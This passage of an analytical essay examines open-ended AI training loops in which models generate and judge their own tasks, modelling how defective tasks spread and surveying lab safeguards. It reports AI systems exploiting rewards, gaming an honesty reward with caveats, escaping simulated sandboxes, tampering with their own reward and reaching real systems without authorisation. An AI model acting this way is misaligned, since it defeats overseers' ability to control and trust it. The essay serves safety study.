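
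The developers had been stricter at an earlier stage of training. People had suggested most of the tasks for that stage after exploring the games, and the developers kept only the ones that a person could finish within a time limit. They describe no such filter for the task setter, only a prompt that asks for achievable tasks. They predict that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", but that depends on the quality of tasks that nobody appears to have audited.

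### Similar loops that went wrong

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, tested a related loop and found that it made an agent much worse. The model Gemma-4-31B received a screen from a Game Boy game, proposed a task, attempted it and judged its own attempt. If it decided it had succeeded, it practised the same task from slightly different starting points and judged those attempts too. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the attempts judged successful, and let the trained model choose which buttons to press.

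Their test consisted of 500 human-written tasks, with programs that detected success by comparing screen images. Average completion fell from 40.7% to 22.6%. In Pokémon Crystal, a game the agent hadn't trained on, it fell from 36% to 4%.

Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model misjudged the agent's practice attempts, in which case the agent was learning to imitate failures. But training on a small range of attempts might have damaged the agent even if every verdict had been right. The result doesn't contradict the one from ASKA, because the two systems differ in almost every respect, including how much human play the agent had learned from and how the judge was tuned. It shows why an independent test matters, since the loss might never have shown up in the model's own verdicts.

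A model's mistakes about success may also be mostly false passes. In *OpenSkill* (2026), an agent revises a set of written skills, and a model-made checker tests the results. The checker disagreed with the correct verdict on 33 tasks, passing 25 failures and failing eight successes. In five of those eight, the tests had failed to run. These counts don't give the checker's error rate, which also depends on how many verdicts were correct. But we'd expect more false passes than false failures when an agent keeps revising its work until a check accepts it.

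*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) analyzes 123 rounds of a loop in which an AI agent proposed new robot skills. It concludes that the evaluators, acceptance rules and memory determined what the loop learned, not the proposer: "A strong optimizer finds the evaluator's errors before it finds the task." The system's description of the robot's body was another source of such errors. A better proposer found them faster, so using a stronger generator with the same judge could make the results worse.

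### Who reviews training environments at the laboratories

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described their safeguards for training. Neither described an open-ended archive of tasks, but both train agents in large numbers of environments.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, and people ruled on the ones it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

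That figure shows that defects were common enough to matter, but it isn't a defect rate, because some flags may have been wrong and Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments escape detection. Even with human review, some flawed environments that the software had correctly flagged stayed in training longer because reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concentrates on monitoring what models do during training. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.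 The company doesn't say who reviews the training tasks.

This kind of monitoring could catch an agent that breaks into another computer, whatever its task. It would be much less likely to catch a robot that earns rewards by standing still, because that doesn't look dangerous.

### How errors accumulate when tasks seed new tasks

SIMA 2's task setter bases its tasks on the current state of a game. In a system like OMNI-EPIC, accepted tasks also serve as examples for later ones, so one false acceptance can lead to others. A simple model with invented numbers shows how far such errors could spread.

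Suppose every new task has one parent in the archive. A sound parent yields a defective child 25% of the time, and a defective parent does so 80% of the time. The judge passes 90% of sound tasks, and it also passes a share m of defective ones, which is its miss rate. If d is the defective share of the current archive, the defective share of new proposals is

b = 0.25(1 − d) + 0.8d

and the defective share of the next generation is

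next d = mb / (mb + 0.9(1 − b)).

The numerator is the number of defective proposals that pass, and the denominator is the total number that pass. If the archive starts with no defects, the share changes as follows.

| Generation | Judge misses 10% of defects | Judge misses 50% of defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 24.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 26.4% |
| Eventually | 4.0% | 26.8% |

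The share of defective tasks levels off because sound parents produce mostly sound children and defective parents produce some sound children too. If defective parents produced defective children no more often than sound parents do, the shares would stay at their first-generation values. Inheritance therefore adds less than half a percentage point with the better judge, but about 11 points with the worse one. With a judge that passed defective tasks as readily as sound ones, the archive would end up about 56% defective.

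However, the calculation assumes that the judge misses defects at random. A judge could also catch 90% of defects by always catching nine kinds out of ten and always missing the tenth. Suppose that 2.5% of a sound parent's children have this tenth kind of defect, 22.5% have defects that the judge always catches, and the rest are sound. Suppose also that a parent with the tenth kind passes it on to 80% of its children, and the rest are sound.

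The first generation is then 3.6% defective, as before. But the hidden defect spreads, reaching about 35% of the archive by the tenth generation and eventually 46%. An audit of the first generation couldn't distinguish this judge from the one whose archive settles at 4%, unless the reviewers noticed that all the defects were of the same kind.

The model leaves out a lot:

- Real archives usually grow instead of replacing each generation. If parents come at random from the whole archive, the share approaches the same value, but more slowly.
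- OMNI-EPIC's generator receives up to ten examples instead of one parent, so a sound example may offset a defective one.
- Training can expose an unsolvable task, and the system can then repair it or record it as a failure.
- Redundancy doesn't pass from parent to child like a coding error. A new task is more likely to repeat an old one as the archive fills up, so a fixed rate of 25% would be wrong.

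Nobody appears to have measured how often defective tasks produce defective children in a real run, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Developers could measure this if they recorded every task's parents and audited some families of tasks. The same records would help with repairs, because removing a defective task leaves its descendants in place. Anthropic made a comparable repair in February 2026, after it found that a model in training was exploiting its rewards. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned to do this.

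### Verdicts that change with the wording

A developer can reduce random misses more easily than consistent ones. GPT-4o's choices between photographs often depended on which came second, and a task judge could be just as unstable. Suppose the judge that misses half of all defects gives an independent verdict each time it receives a task in different words. Requiring each task to pass under two wordings would let through 25% of defective tasks and 81% of sound ones. In the first version of the model above, this would cut the archive's eventual defective share from 27% to 13%. If the judge made the same mistakes both times, the second check would not change which tasks got through.

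The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluations that models generate for themselves as biased and unstable. Asking a model the same question several times helps with the instability but not with the bias.

There is little direct evidence about how task judges respond to rewording. The closest case is in *MedSkill-E²* (2026), where a model reviews written instructions for medical agents. One rule for classifying genetic variants requires a number to be above a threshold for one type of evidence and below it for another. Two candidate sets of instructions wrongly used "greater than" for both. The reviewer flagged the mistake in one candidate and accepted the other, which scored 13 out of 13 in validation but got five answers wrong on the final test that had previously been correct. This is one case, and the candidates differed in other ways, so it shows only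 that a reviewer can be inconsistent about the same error.

Wording also affects the generator. In the robot loop, *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* found that the proposer responded far more to how the system described its acceptance rules than to increased reasoning effort, which had no visible effect. A developer who rewrites a judge's criteria and also includes them in the generator's prompt therefore changes both the tasks and the verdicts, and can't tell from the acceptance rate alone which improved.

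### Narrowing variety

A long run can also go wrong if its tasks are sound but become too similar. This happens partly because language models tend to produce similar outputs. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' outputs resembled one another far more than people's did. Using one company's model to generate tasks and another's to judge them may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

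According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a model without outside correction is likely to keep proposing the neat, familiar tasks it rates most probable and to neglect rare but demanding ones. This claim comes from a summary of a research problem, not a measurement of a long run, and it concerns subjects where no program can check the answers.

The best-known form of narrowing occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Most generators in this field have fixed weights, so they can't narrow this way, though Absolute Zero's could. An archive can have a similar effect, because earlier verdicts determine which examples the generator receives.

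This can happen even if no defective task passes. Suppose an archive contains ten equally common kinds of task, all sound, and every child is the same kind as its parent. If the judge passes 90% of bridge tasks but only 60% of the others, bridges would grow from 10% of the archive to 46% after five generations and 86% after ten. A real generator sometimes switches to another kind of task, which would slow this growth, and OMNI-EPIC's 200 untrained rounds did spread to many new settings.

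However, tasks with new settings don't always require new skills. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a "Diversity Illusion" as a key reason why self-play training collapses in language models that set themselves reasoning problems. Its remedy combines a penalty based on a memory of earlier problems with a measure of variety that compares the skills needed to solve them. The measure relies on expressing problems as code, so it may not suit tasks that are hard to formalise.

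Li and colleagues' survey of environments for language-model agents describes two common ways to keep a collection varied. Some systems filter out new samples too similar to existing ones, and others track which categories and combinations of tools the collection covers. Tracking coverage can reveal what is missing. A similarity filter might reject the fiftieth bridge, but it wouldn't show that the archive has no ramps.

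Rules against repetition can also suppress useful requests. The proposer in the 123-round robot loop could request research on a missing capability. At one point it found an earlier request in its history and did not repeat it, writing "I do not duplicate that request", so the capability was still missing.

An agent's solutions can become less varied even when its tasks are varied. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that a language model training on its own code first improved and then collapsed, and that changes of task weren't the main cause. It attributes the collapse to continued training, which narrowed the model's solutions to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards. Success rates alone wouldn't distinguish such a collapse from tasks becoming too hard, so a generator that receives only success rates might respond with easier tasks, which wouldn't fix the cause.

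### Properties nobody asks the judge about

Suppose a generator writes a trading game in which the agent must sell a shopkeeper a cracked pot without letting him notice the crack. The task may be new, learnable and moderately difficult, and its reward may match the description exactly. It would then have none of the four defects, so a judge that assessed them perfectly would accept it. A judge prompted to look for surprising tasks might even favour it. Nobody asked the judge to consider whether the agent should learn to deceive.

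Making the judge better at detecting the four defects doesn't help with tasks that reward deception. Suppose 1% of the children of ordinary tasks reward deception, as do 80% of the children of tasks that already reward it. If the judge passes these tasks as often as any others, they will eventually make up about 5% of the archive.

Developers can ask the judge model whether a task rewards deception, but the condition has to be a separate requirement that can rule a task out. OMNI-EPIC's prompt accepts a task that meets any one of five conditions. Adding "does not reward deception" as a sixth would let in every task that doesn't reward deception, including dull ones, and would still let in tasks that reward deception but are fun to watch. Developers also have to think of each such property in advance, which is difficult when the system is meant to produce tasks they haven't thought of.

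Naming a property doesn't ensure that the reward measures it, either. During the run that Anthropic partly discarded, the model kept piling up disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

There is some evidence that what a task rewards can affect an agent's behaviour well beyond that task. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments whose rewards were open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulated computer systems, where another language model supplied the results of every action. The trained model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox meant to isolate it and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public models, didn't behave as badly.

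That comparison is useful because it starts from the same model. But all 80 environments were open to cheating, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a few are mixed in with thousands of sound ones. The environments were also faulty, whereas the cracked-pot game works as designed. The result makes it plausible that the effects of training on deceptive tasks would spread in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

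Unsolvable tasks may encourage bad behaviour as well as waste time. Anthropic found that environments which an agent can't solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. It advises outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because an agent that can't complete a task will often look for another way, possibly outside the limits of the exercise. An agent with access to software tools has many more ways to do this than R2D2 does when it faces a gap too wide to cross.

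### Control against creativity

The concern that open-ended systems produce things nobody planned is older than these judges. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued that such systems raise safety problems of their own, chiefly whether people can control the systems' creativity productively and predictably. They thought that artificial life research, which has long studied continual innovation in evolving systems, could help answer that question. Clune and Lehman later worked on OMNI.

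These systems offer some evidence that creativity and control conflict. Eurekaverse and RLVE, in which people chose the kinds of task, avoided most faulty success checks but couldn't invent new kinds. OMNI-EPIC could invent them, but its success checks were much less reliable.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that working without explicit guidance towards a goal lets an open-ended system find new things but makes it hard to steer. Because the system keeps changing, guidance that worked at first may stop working, so people have to keep updating it. The paper also argues that the usual approach to alignment doesn't fit such a system, because that approach assumes a fixed objective designed by people, while the system's objectives can change over time and emerge from interactions among agents, models, tools and environments.

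The second step fits the evidence well. OMNI-EPIC's prompt lists what the R2D2 robot can't do, and that list would be wrong for a robot with arms. The hovering-cube detector caught a smaller share of failures after the robot arm improved.

The third step fits less well, at least for current systems. Every task in OMNI-EPIC has an explicit reward, and the judge follows written criteria that a developer can change. But nobody specifies the collection of tasks as a whole, so nobody specifies the overall set of skills and habits that training on it produces. A reviewer who looks at tasks one at a time can miss a problem at that level, just as a judge can fill an archive with bridge tasks even though each verdict is reasonable.

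These hazards can also arise outside open-ended systems. Anthropic found exploitable rewards in environments that had human owners, and it asked those owners to test and repair them. This seems to me a reason for more concern about open-ended training, since a task that one model wrote and another accepted may have no owner to repair it.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for building such systems, but it too treats safety as a minimum requirement. It proposes working on safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the safety solutions may depend on the system's design. This is a good argument against trying to finish the safety work first. Developers can't measure how defects spread through an archive, for example, until they have one to study.

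Researchers could accept both positions by studying open-ended systems in simulation without releasing them, since the 2025 paper's title calls for safety before deployment, not before research. That compromise depends on the simulation staying cut off from real systems. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because someone had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection.
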